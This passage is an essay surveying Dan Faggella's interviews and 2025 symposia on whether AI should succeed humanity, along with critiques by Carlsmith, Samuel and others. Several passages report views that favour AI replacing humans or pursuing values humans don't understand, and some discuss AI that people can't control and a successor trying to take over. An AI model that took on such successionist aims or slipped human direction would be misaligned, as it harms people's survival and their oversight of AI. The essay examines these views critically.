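Shear co-founded the streaming site Twitch and was interim chief executive of OpenAI for a few days in November 2023. He now runs Softmax, a company working on what it calls organic alignment. In the notes to The Trajectory's *AGI as "Another Kind of Cell" in the Tissue of Life* (2025), Faggella says Shear envisions AGI as a living system, like a new kind of cell that joins the tissue of intelligent life.

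The comparison suggests how AI could fit in without a master. Cells in a healthy body divide in response to signals around them, and some die when the body no longer needs them, but no single cell directs the rest. A cell that goes back to multiplying regardless of those signals is cancerous. If AI systems could belong to a community with humans in this way, Sutton's worry about slavery would be much weaker, because nobody would own them.

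But nearly all the cells in a body have the same genes, so a skin cell that dies for the body still helps copies of its genes reach the next generation. People and AI systems have no such common interest, so one would have to come from something else. A body also replaces millions of skin cells without being any worse off, which is a reason for humans to worry if they expect their role to be like that of the cells.

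Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, bases his argument on mergers between unrelated organisms, so it doesn't depend on shared genes. In the notes to *AGI Symbiosis and the Arrow of Intelligence*, Faggella summarises Agüera y Arcas's view that life moves in one direction, towards more complexity and closer interdependence, through cooperation and merging. The standard example of such a merger is the mitochondrion, which supplies most of a cell's energy and descends from a free-living bacterium that ended up inside another cell more than a billion years ago.

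He has also studied how complexity could arise on a computer. In *Computational Life* (2024), he and his colleagues filled a pool with short strings of random bytes. They repeatedly joined two strings end to end, ran the result as a program that could overwrite itself, and separated the halves. Not much happened for a long time, but in many runs self-copying programs then appeared and took over the pool, although nobody had written one or set copying as a goal. Agüera y Arcas explains this as a kind of merging, in which fragments that copy a little combine into larger programs that copy better.

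The experiment supports his claim that complexity can grow by combination, but it is less reassuring about how humans would fare if they combined with AI. Human mitochondria have kept only 37 genes and can't live on their own. Humans could likewise end up supplying something a larger system needs while losing the ability to live or make decisions apart from it, though Faggella doubts that humans would be even that useful.

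Boyden works on the kind of neuroscience that a closer union would need. He helped develop optogenetics, which makes chosen neurons respond to light so that researchers can switch them on and off. Faggella's title describes neurobiology as a "bridge" to a worthy successor, and knowing which brain processes produce feeling would help researchers tell whether a machine can feel.

### Carlsmith and Hanson on what competition rewards

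The direction Agüera y Arcas describes leads to a good outcome only if the things that win are also worth having, and Carlsmith doubts that they will be. In the notes to The Trajectory's *A Wiser, AI-Powered Civilization is the "Successor"*, Faggella presents Carlsmith's successor as a civilisation that grows wiser, using AI tools for clearer thinking and better philosophy. Such a future should be judged by whether its inhabitants keep learning what is good and can act on what they learn.

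Carlsmith (2025) had explained the main threat to this four months earlier, in *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*. He started from the thought that power wins competitions and that power isn't the same as goodness, so enough competition may strip away whatever doesn't help anyone win. He compared this to an intense job that allows only as much holiday as keeps people productive, and suggested that consciousness might be limited in the same way.

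He expects AI to outcompete human labour almost everywhere but doesn't think this alone dooms human values. When parents hire a guard to protect their children, the guard does the work but serves the parents' values. AI systems could likewise compete on behalf of people who can't. A utilitarian could then copy every move that a rival who wants only paperclips makes to gain resources, and use those resources differently at the end. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gave the name "strategy-stealing assumption" to the idea that good agents can always do this.

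Carlsmith thinks it may fail against what he calls locusts, agents that want to grow and consume as fast as possible for its own sake. Locusts that reach a galaxy might burn all of it to get to the next one 1% faster. If two groups set out together at steady speeds, a 1% advantage is enough to arrive first at every distant galaxy. Anyone who wanted to use the galaxies for something would have to burn them too or fall behind. In an ordinary arms race both sides would gain from a treaty, but locusts have no reason to sign one because they like the waste. Good agents may also handicap themselves by refusing to lie, protecting frail humans, or stopping to think. Carlsmith admits that much of this depends on physics he isn't expert in, including whether a galaxy is easier to defend than to conquer.

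The obvious remedy is to limit competition, such as by forbidding anyone to create agents with locust-like values. Carlsmith found this frightening too. He compared it to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him. A power strong enough to enforce such limits could become a tyranny or stop the world from learning. He still concluded that the best futures would require substantial limits on competition.

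Carlsmith also considered whether a locust world would be so bad. Locusts would have to be extremely intelligent to build good enough spaceships, and if any mind that can model itself is conscious, their world would contain plenty of consciousness. He thinks this is too uncertain to bet on. He also doesn't think we can count on moral truth to save us. Believing correct mathematics usually makes people more powerful, but if believing some mathematical error did so instead, enough selection would fill the world with minds that believed the error. Selection could spread false moral beliefs in the same way.

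He also answers Faggella's argument from evolution, using an example in which small fish give rise to medium-sized fish, which will give rise to big fish that eat them. A medium-sized fish can be glad that the process produced it and still want the process to stop there. This seems right to me, at least against the claim that a process which produced us must be worth continuing. Faggella's argument also needs the claim that the big fish's life is worth more.

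Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, worries that there is too little competition. According to Faggella's notes to The Trajectory's *A Successor Must be Adaptive*, Hanson warns that humanity is losing its ability to adapt, and that without radical change the present world order will probably collapse and give way to something more adaptive.

He argues that cultures evolve by selection. People copy one another's habits, and cultures with useful habits tend to spread. In a passage quoted in *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, he writes that this works only if there is enough variety and selection to keep up with changes in the environment and with the internal drift of cultures. According to *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, an outline of a talk he gave in 2024, he thinks this process has gone wrong because the number of separate cultures has fallen steeply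 over the last couple of centuries, and war and famine now eliminate fewer of them. Harmful norms can therefore spread almost everywhere before anything corrects them.

Falling birth rates are Hanson's favourite example. If women in a population have 1.4 children each, when about 2.1 would keep its size steady, each generation is two-thirds the size of the one before. After five generations, the population is about 13% of its original size. The Amish have been doubling roughly every twenty years, and at that rate about 400,000 of them would become 400 million in two centuries. Such a trend may well not last, but it shows how one culture could replace another without a war, whatever their members think of each other's values.

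Hanson has said he would be a bit more optimistic if human-level AI, or emulations of human minds, arrived before our civilisation falls. Such minds could multiply quickly and in many varieties, which would presumably bring back the selection that human cultures have lost. In Info-Tech's *AI Is Probably the End of Humanity (and Why That's OK)*, he argues that we should think of AIs as our descendants.

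Carlsmith and Hanson would count different futures as failures. Carlsmith would say a civilisation had failed if it owned every galaxy but nobody in it cared about anything except growth. He would also count a world that locked in today's values for ever as a failure, however pleasant it was, because it would have stopped learning. Hanson would say a thoughtful, gentle civilisation had failed if it examined its values carefully but had too few children and disappeared.

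A civilisation has to survive to reflect, so Carlsmith can accept that a successor must be adaptive. Hanson doesn't hold that whatever survives is good, and he wants to save cherished parts of our culture from the civilisations that replace it. They disagree mainly about what to do. Carlsmith would restrict some kinds of competition worldwide, while Hanson thinks that a single world culture under weak competition caused our current trouble. Carlsmith partly agrees, since he said in his talk that there was something real in the fear of a uniform and maladaptive world culture.

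One compromise would be to let many cultures compete but ban certain ways of winning, just as market competition allows bankruptcy but not murder. Hanson might be open to something like this. He warned in his post *Directed Culture Trials* that civilisations may keep falling and rising unless we find ways to drive adaptation other than mass death and fragmentation. But somebody would have to enforce the bans everywhere for a very long time, and if the enforcer's values drifted, no rival would be left to replace it.

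Faggella's two traits, sentience and autopoiesis, aren't enough to show that a successor is worthy, because sentient locusts that keep inventing new ways to consume galaxies might have both.

Wilson has long argued that selfish individuals beat generous ones within a group, while generous groups beat selfish groups. Faggella's title extends this to the whole Earth, which is hard to do because the Earth has no other planets to compete with. The CastFox notes for Wilson's episode include the suggestion that humanity should act as a steward of evolution, deliberately guiding how life changes without keeping it in its present form.

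### The San Francisco and New York symposia

Faggella also put his question to invited audiences in 2025. WIRED reported in June on a symposium he had held in a $30 million mansion in San Francisco. About 100 people from the major AI labs and intellectual circles came, according to *AI Experts Gather to Brainstorm Humanity's Future* in Today's General Counsel. Tangermann's *Top AI Researchers Meet to Discuss What Comes After Humanity* quotes a LinkedIn post in which Faggella boasted of founders whose companies were worth between $100 million and $5 billion.

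The writer Ginevera Davis argued there that it may be futile to hard-code human values into AI. She proposed "cosmic alignment", in which AI would pursue values that humans don't yet understand. Johnson, who appeared on the podcast six months later, warned that people who build AI without understanding consciousness may create entities they can't control or trust. Faggella closed the event by calling for what he names axiological cosmism, after axiology, the theory of value. He wants to expand value through the universe instead of only serving human needs.

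Davis's proposal faces the problem Aaronson had raised of how to judge values that nobody understands. Johnson's warning is a reason to learn more before building anything of the kind.

Faggella told WIRED that he held the event because people at the big labs know AGI is likely to end humanity but don't talk about it, since "the incentives don't permit it". He added that his group was, if anything, advocating slower AI progress, to make sure it was going in the right direction. The guest list fits badly with that aim, because founders of billion-dollar AI companies have strong reasons not to slow down, and a cosmic purpose for their work might encourage them to go faster.

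In September Faggella held another symposium, by invitation only, at the New York Academy of Sciences. The fullest account is Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). Its reporter attended on the condition that only keynote speakers be quoted by name. Attendees included employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and people from think tanks that shape American AI policy.

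In his talk, Faggella said that we could tie our moral hopes to "23 chromosomes" forever or ask "the cosmic questions". He described consciousness as a flame that may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe, and humanity as the torch that carries it for now. He suggested that if AI could carry the flame much further and experience forms of bliss that we can't imagine, we should let it. The audience applauded loudly. But nobody knows whether AI can be conscious, and the metaphor makes it easy to forget that humanity consists of people, most of whom would prefer to go on living.

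Over drinks afterwards, some guests went further than Faggella does. A biologist wanted AI to work out how to merge with humans and then direct its own evolution, and expected only a select group of people to make it through. A researcher from one of the big AI companies didn't mind if no humans survived, reasoning that AI had learned from human writing and the human spirit would live on in it. That wouldn't be enough to make the AI a worthy successor by Faggella's criteria, because it might not be sentient.

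Brad Carson, a former congressman who now leads the AI policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argued against succession of any kind. "I want AI to be a tool that allows human flourishing!" he told the room, and he insisted that this option was available. Faggella called him a brave man and said that this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him. Faggella was joking, but he was also conceding that most people outside the room don't want the future being discussed in it.

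It's less clear that Carson's option of keeping AI as a tool will stay available. Carlsmith's example of the guard shows how it could work, with AI doing the labour and human values directing it. But his example of the locusts shows how it could fail, if people who keep AI as a tool lose out to others who let it grow without restraint. If the tools turn out to be conscious, Sutton's objection to slavery would apply to them. Carson's position is strongest if developers can build very capable AI that has no experiences. He would also need rival countries to choose the same option, and he appeared on the podcast on 24 October as part of Faggella's series on AGI relations between the United States and China.

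## The 2026 interviews and the public criticism

Faggella released sixteen more Worthy Successor interviews between January and late September 2026. The dates in this table up to May come from CastFox, and those for August and September come from Faggella's list in *The Trajectory*. As of 6 October, the David Pearce interview was the latest.

| Episode | Date (2026) | Guest | Field | Faggella's title |
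|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 9 January | Brian Thomas Swimme | Cosmology | Life Is Bigger Than Humanity |
| 20 | 23 January | Susan Schneider | Philosophy of mind | Intelligence Is Everywhere, Consciousness Maybe Not |
| 21 | 30 January | John Smart | Futures studies | Evolution from Cells to Super-intelligence |
| 22 | 13 February | Stephen Wolfram | Computation and complexity | In a Sea of Complexity, Does a "Successor" Exist? |
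| 23 | 27 February | Francis Heylighen | Complex systems | The Self-Organizing Universe After Humans |
| 24 | 6 March | Weaver Weinbaum | Theory of intelligence | Designing Intelligence for Freedom and Care |
| 25 | 13 March | Luciano Floridi | Philosophy of information | How Life Could Flourish in the Information Ocean |
| 26 | 20 March | Ben Goertzel | AGI research | The Primordial Soup of AGI Minds |
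| 27 | 17 April | Lee Spector | Evolutionary computation | The Next Phase of Evolution Is Artificial |
| 28 | 24 April | Vincent C. Müller | Philosophy of AI | AI Is Accelerating - But Toward What? |
| 29 | 8 May | Terrence Deacon | Anthropology and cognitive science | AI Is a "Deep Fake of Intelligence" |
| 30 | 22 May | Benjamin Bratton | Philosophy of technology | Planetary Computation and the Future of Life |
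| 31 | Summer | Henry Shevlin | Philosophy of cognitive science | The Life Force Beyond Biology |
| 32 | Summer | Probably Hod Lipson | Robotics | Unknown |
| 33 | 14 August | Davidad (David Dalrymple) | AI safety | Merger, Wisdom, and the Fate of Man |
| 34 | 25 September | David Pearce | Philosophy | A Negative Utilitarian Vision for AGI |

Assigning the remaining interview number to Lipson, who builds robots at Columbia University, is a guess. A fragment of notes for a Lipson interview in the series was online by 22 July, and all the other numbers belong to other guests.

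Four of the first six guests (Sutton, Aaronson, Hawkins and Bach) had done AI research or worked at an AI company. In 2025 three of twelve had, and in episodes 19 to 30 two of twelve had (Goertzel and Spector), or three counting Weinbaum, who founded the computing project NuNet. So most of the move away from AI researchers had happened by the end of 2025. The mix of other guests changed in 2026. In 2025 they included biologists, businesspeople and an economist, while episodes 19 to 30 had four philosophers, a cosmologist and four people who study evolution or complex systems. These guests have thought hard about what intelligence is and why it might matter, but most have no special knowledge of what the AI companies will build.

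### Goertzel and others on evolution's next step

Several of the new guests see AI as continuing something much older than humanity. According to Faggella's notes in *The Trajectory*, Swimme treats humanity as one expression of a larger creative process, and asks how people might take part in it wisely rather than how they can stay relevant forever. Heylighen applies evolution to everything from atoms to civilisations, with occasional leaps to a new level of organisation. In the notes to The Trajectory's *Benjamin Bratton* (2026), Bratton describes intelligence as a planetary-scale process that technology and evolution shape together. Spector routinely uses artificial evolution in his research, developing computer programs through variation and selection.

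Smart goes further and thinks intelligence develops through constrained stages, from chemistry to biology to nervous systems to digital machines. If he is right, something like AGI would appear wherever life developed far enough, and people could affect its timing and character but not whether it appeared. The evidence for this is thin, because we have only one planet to look at and can't tell from a single case whether the sequence was bound to happen.

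Weinbaum thinks intelligence should expand the range of possible goals and values, not just optimise for goals that somebody set beforehand. This interests him more than where intelligence is heading. In The Trajectory's notes, Müller points to the trouble current systems have with the physical world and with coordinating their different abilities, and asks what goals AI development should serve, a question people tend to skip when they talk about a next step.

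Goertzel, who had warned in the podcast's first series that regulating AGI could backfire, has the most practical plan of the group. He leads SingularityNET, a network on which AI programs by different developers can buy services from one another. In his title, Faggella compares the result to the primordial soup, the mixture of chemicals in which life may have begun. In this picture, nobody has to design the successor, just as nobody designed the first living thing. Developers would contribute many specialised programs, and minds with general abilities would eventually arise from combinations of them. Goertzel has long argued for spreading ownership this way because a single company or government would shape AGI to suit itself.

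The soup comparison also shows a weakness in the plan. In Agüera y Arcas's experiment with random programs, the programs that copied themselves best took over the pool. An open network would reward AI systems that attract customers and hardware, and these needn't be the ones with the richest experience or the best values. Once a bad kind of system had spread, nobody could remove it. Goertzel could fairly reply that the big AI companies are under competitive pressure too. His proposal would change who holds power over AI more than it would change which systems competition favors.

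### Schneider and Floridi on what has to matter

Schneider's title describes intelligence as being everywhere but casts doubt on whether consciousness is. According to Faggella's notes, she distinguishes life from consciousness and explains how a fluent chatbot can talk as if it were conscious without being conscious. A chatbot learns from a vast amount of text in which people describe their pains and joys, so it can produce similar descriptions whether or not it feels anything.

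In her book *Artificial You* (2019), she described a test she had devised with the astrophysicist Edwin Turner to get round this problem. Developers would keep an AI away from everything humans have said about consciousness, then see whether it could grasp ideas like swapping bodies or surviving death. If it could, that would be some evidence of an inner life. The test doesn't work on ordinary chatbots, because they have been trained on human writing about consciousness.

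She also suggested in the book that greater intelligence might bring less consciousness. People consciously concentrate on what is new or difficult, such as learning to drive, and later do it almost automatically. A superintelligence might be so expert at everything that hardly anything needed its conscious attention. This is speculative, and it fits Faggella's ideal successor poorly, since a mind that keeps exploring would keep meeting things it wasn't expert in. But it gives a reason why the systems that Faggella hopes will be both capable and sentient might be capable without being sentient.

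Later guests disagree about machine consciousness. Shevlin argues, in the notes to The Trajectory's *Henry Shevlin*, that many of the qualities we associate with life and moral value may not be confined to biology. Pearce thinks a digital mind is a contradiction in terms. According to Faggella's notes, he holds that animal nervous systems achieve phenomenal binding, which makes a person experience colour, shape and movement as one scene, and that digital computers don't. If he is right, a worthy successor in Faggella's sense could be a descendant of humans or some new biological creature, but not a program running on ordinary chips.

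Floridi gives sentience a much smaller role. He uses "infosphere" to mean the whole environment of informational things, including people. In *The Ethics of Information* (2013), he argued that everything in it has at least a minimal claim to exist and flourish. He used "entropy", in a different sense from physicists, to mean the destruction or impoverishment of such things. In his view, people should avoid causing entropy, prevent it, remove it, and also help the infosphere to flourish.

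Someone who followed Floridi would judge a successor by what it does to everything around it, more than by how far its mind exceeds ours. By that standard, an AI that erased every human language to make room for blissful computation would do great harm, even if total pleasure went up. Floridi has also described AI as agency without intelligence, which suggests that people need terms for sharing the world with it more than a plan for handing the world over.

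Floridi's view has difficulty settling conflicts. He lets stronger claims override weaker ones, so he doesn't have to save a database before a child. But most people would say the child comes first because the child can suffer, which makes sentience central again.

### Wolfram on whether minds can be ranked

Faggella's case for a successor depends on a scale that ranks minds from lower to higher. His comparisons with sea snails and goldfinches put humans in the middle. Stephen Wolfram, who created the software Mathematica, doubts that such a scale exists. In the notes to The Trajectory's episode *Stephen Wolfram*, he argues that the weather and geological processes may perform computations as sophisticated as those of the human mind.

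His reasons go back to *A New Kind of Science* (2002), in which he studied rows of cells that change colour by simple rules. Under Rule 30, the next colour of a cell depends on its present colour *C* and those of its left and right neighbours, *L* and *R*. With 1 for black and 0 for white, the rule is:

new colour = *L* XOR (*C* OR *R*)

The cell turns black if either its left neighbour is black or at least one of the other two cells is, but not both. Starting from a single black cell, this produces a pattern so irregular that Wolfram has used it to generate random numbers. Matthew Cook, who worked for Wolfram, proved that a similar rule, Rule 110, can carry out any computation that an ordinary computer can.

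Wolfram generalised from such cases to what he calls the principle of computational equivalence. He holds that almost any process whose behaviour isn't obviously simple is as sophisticated as any other. On this view, brains and storms have both reached the maximum, so nothing could be more sophisticated than we are. We call brains but not storms intelligent because brains have aims we recognise. A posthuman mind would be one more pattern in the ruliad, his name for all possible computations taken together, and it's unclear what would make it our successor rather than just something different.

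The principle is a conjecture, and even if it is true, it only concerns what a system could compute with the right starting conditions and unlimited time and memory. By this standard, two computers are equivalent even if one takes a century to do what the other does in a second. Nobody knows how to set up a thunderstorm to plan a hospital. Faggella can therefore still rank minds by what they can do or how richly they experience things.

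But he has to choose which of these to count, and he won't find the answer in physics. Levin compares minds by the size of their goals and Johnson by the symmetry of their experience, so they could easily rank the same two minds in opposite orders. Wolfram's argument is a good reason to doubt that all minds fit on a single scale from amoebas to gods, but a weaker reason to think that no mind is better than another in any way that matters.

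Wolfram also holds that ideas such as goodness and suffering may not extend beyond the present human context. That claim seems too strong for suffering, since an injured dog plainly suffers. Davidad takes nearly the opposite view. He told Faggella that a worthy successor needs wisdom, which he defines as grasping facts about what ought to be, just as knowledge is grasping facts about what is. His view depends on the moral realism that Aaronson only hoped was true, and if Wolfram is right, there may be no such facts for a posthuman mind to grasp.

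### Deacon on whether present AI leads to a mind

Deacon challenges a different premise, that today's AI is an early stage of what Faggella is asking about. In the notes to The Trajectory's *Terrence Deacon*, he describes large language models as statistical models built from human text. He calls them a "deep fake" of intelligence because they simulate language without wanting, knowing or caring about what is true. Notes to his interview on the podcast Hunger for Wholeness describe today's AI more mildly, as a simulation of intelligence.

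He sets out the theory behind this in his book *Incomplete Nature* (2011), where he imagines a very simple system on the way to life. Two molecules speed up each other's formation, and a by-product of the reactions assembles itself into a shell. Without the shell, the reactions would use up their materials and the molecules would drift apart, but the shell closes around them before that happens. If it later breaks open near fresh materials, the reactions start again and rebuild it.

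Each process in this system maintains the conditions that the other needs, so the system has something to lose. Deacon thinks wanting and meaning grow out of this kind of self-maintenance. A language model doesn't maintain itself this way. People pay for its electricity, and giving a false answer doesn't deprive it of anything it needs to keep existing. On this view, making the model larger improves the imitation but doesn't bring it any closer to a mind that cares.

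His argument is more convincing about caring than about intelligence. Although a simulated storm gets no one wet, simulated arithmetic gives real answers, and a proof's validity doesn't depend on what produced it. "Built from human text" also no longer fully describes the models, because developers now train them by trial and error on tasks with checkable answers. This training makes them more capable but doesn't obviously give them anything at stake. A developer could make an AI earn the money for its own hardware, but people would still dispute whether it cared about anything.

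Faggella can accept most of this. He already requires autopoiesis, and Deacon has given him a reason to think that a system without it might lack more than growth. But he would have to give up any assumption that progress in language models is progress towards a worthy successor. It could just as well lead to an unworthy one, since a very capable imitation could still end up in control.

He has since begun a new series, Stewarding the Flame, about what life has that non-life lacks. Its guests also disagree. According to Faggella's notes, Connor Glass, who runs an implant company, thinks AI already meets his definition of life. Stuart Kauffman, a complexity theorist, argues that living things build themselves out of matter while computers only move symbols around, and suggests that self-building robots may be the real reason for caution. The biologist Eörs Szathmáry thinks the real danger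 of advanced AI is its ability to evolve, more than its intelligence or any consciousness it might have. Kauffman and Szathmáry worry about something close to the autopoiesis that Faggella wants in a successor, and people would have great trouble controlling a machine that had it.

### Samuel's case for a new humanism

Public criticism of the worthy successor idea grew during 2026. Sigal Samuel, who had reported from the New York symposium, published the best-known case against successionism on 28 May in Vox. She argues that nothing is valuable from a cosmic vantage point, because value is "always value to someone". When successionists say that a more valuable species may take our place, she asks who it would be more valuable to. Humans are valuable to humans, she argues, and that is reason enough for us to refuse to be replaced.

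She doesn't conclude that humans should stay as they are. She argues that "human" has never been a fixed category, since farming changed our jaws and algorithms are changing our attention. She therefore objects to Pope Leo's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, which calls on people to remain profoundly human. As she reads that position, technology that cures disease is acceptable but technology that augments the species is not. She thinks this gives too little guidance when brain chips and gene editing may soon let people direct their own evolution. In her view, humanists need to say what they want our species to become, because otherwise only the successionists will have an answer.

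Samuel cites the philosopher Shannon Vallor, who calls the older view "the naive version of humanism". In *The AI Mirror* (2024), Vallor drew on José Ortega y Gasset's idea that human beings have to keep making themselves. She argued that AI trained on records of the past tends to reflect that past back at us. This suggests that one way to judge a technology is by whether people can still decide what to become after they adopt it. An implant that restores speech would easily meet that standard, but handing all important decisions to AI would not, even if the AI were kind.

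Faggella's best reply is that a sentient successor would also be someone whose life had value to them, so Samuel's first premise doesn't by itself put humans first. Singer would add that it is dangerous to rest the argument on what is "valuable to us", since any group could use the same reasoning against outsiders. Both replies have some force once such minds exist but much less before then, because a mind that is never created can't be wronged. Samuel's argument is therefore better at showing that we needn't build a successor than at showing how to treat one.

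Politically, she worries that successionism is gaining powerful supporters. She points to the accelerationists and to investors who want new cities or colonies outside the control of democratic governments. This worry applies only partly to Faggella, because he says he wants AI progress to slow down. In The Gray Area's *The people who want AI to replace us*, she also discussed how successionism borrows from religious ideas of salvation. The resemblance may help explain the applause in New York, though it doesn't make the view false.

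### Successionism as an ideology

Other critics, writing largely for people in and around AI research, ask why successionism appeals to clever people. They distinguish the claim that humans shouldn't steer the future from the claim that human experience needn't be part of what makes the future good, though the two are often made together. Someone could accept AI judges because they can't be bribed, for example, and still object to human extinction.

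The critics also object to the way successionists take something people love, pick out an abstract quality in it, and argue that a world with more of that quality would be better. They reply that a man who loves his wife for her sense of humour wouldn't swap her for a funnier stranger.

The abstract qualities also tend to give bad results when taken to extremes. On one standard definition, for example, the complexity of a string of digits is the length of the shortest program that prints it. Random digits score highest, because no program can print them without more or less listing them. A novel of the same length scores lower because language has patterns. A universe of pure static would therefore score higher than one full of literature. The critics suspect that Faggella's "potentia" avoids this problem only because he hasn't defined it precisely enough for anyone to work out what its extreme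 would be.

The critics trace the appeal of such reasoning to several habits of mind. Scientists and programmers often love mathematics because it is purer than ordinary life. Institutions have taught people to trust procedures over anyone's judgement. Moral progress has often meant extending concern to outsiders, so extending it to AI looks like the next step. The critics admire some of these habits and grant that an idea's history doesn't refute it. As a remedy, they propose that people accept that they may protect themselves and their descendants without first proving that humanity is the best possible use of the universe.

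Several of Faggella's guests have a better answer to the charge about extremes than he does. Weinbaum's open-ended intelligence has no fixed quantity to maximise, and Ngo's view that many futures are acceptable leaves room for particular people and attachments. Davidad likewise resisted giving everyone a single role. These views are harder to refute with the example of a universe of static, but they are harder to apply, because if growth has no measure, people will struggle to tell a flourishing civilisation from one that is merely changing.

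The proposed remedy, letting people pursue goals without justifying them to anyone, would also let AI developers try to build a successor and let a successor try to take over. The critics need a further rule, such as one against getting what you want by destroying or dispossessing others. That rule would forbid a violent replacement but not a slow one in which people prefer AI companions, have fewer children each generation and leave their property to machines. Anyone who thinks this would still be a tragedy has to argue that human life is worth continuing, rather than rely on people's right to continue it.

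### Replacing humanity and discussing it

Few of these critics object to asking the question. Samuel writes that it "cannot be ignored", and Carson argued against succession at Faggella's own event. The critics of successionism as an ideology worry that attention could help it spread, but they decided to argue against it at length anyway.

The case against discussing succession is that people who hear Faggella's question often enough may start to treat succession as settled and only the choice of successor as open. CastFox estimates from chart positions that a new episode gets between 3,800 and 17,000 listeners in its first month or so. That is a small audience, though it could be influential if many of them build AI. But listeners who work at AI companies would also hear Wolfram's and Deacon's doubts.

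The symposia are harder to defend on this ground than the podcast, because outsiders couldn't hear and respond to the private conversations in New York as they can with the interviews.
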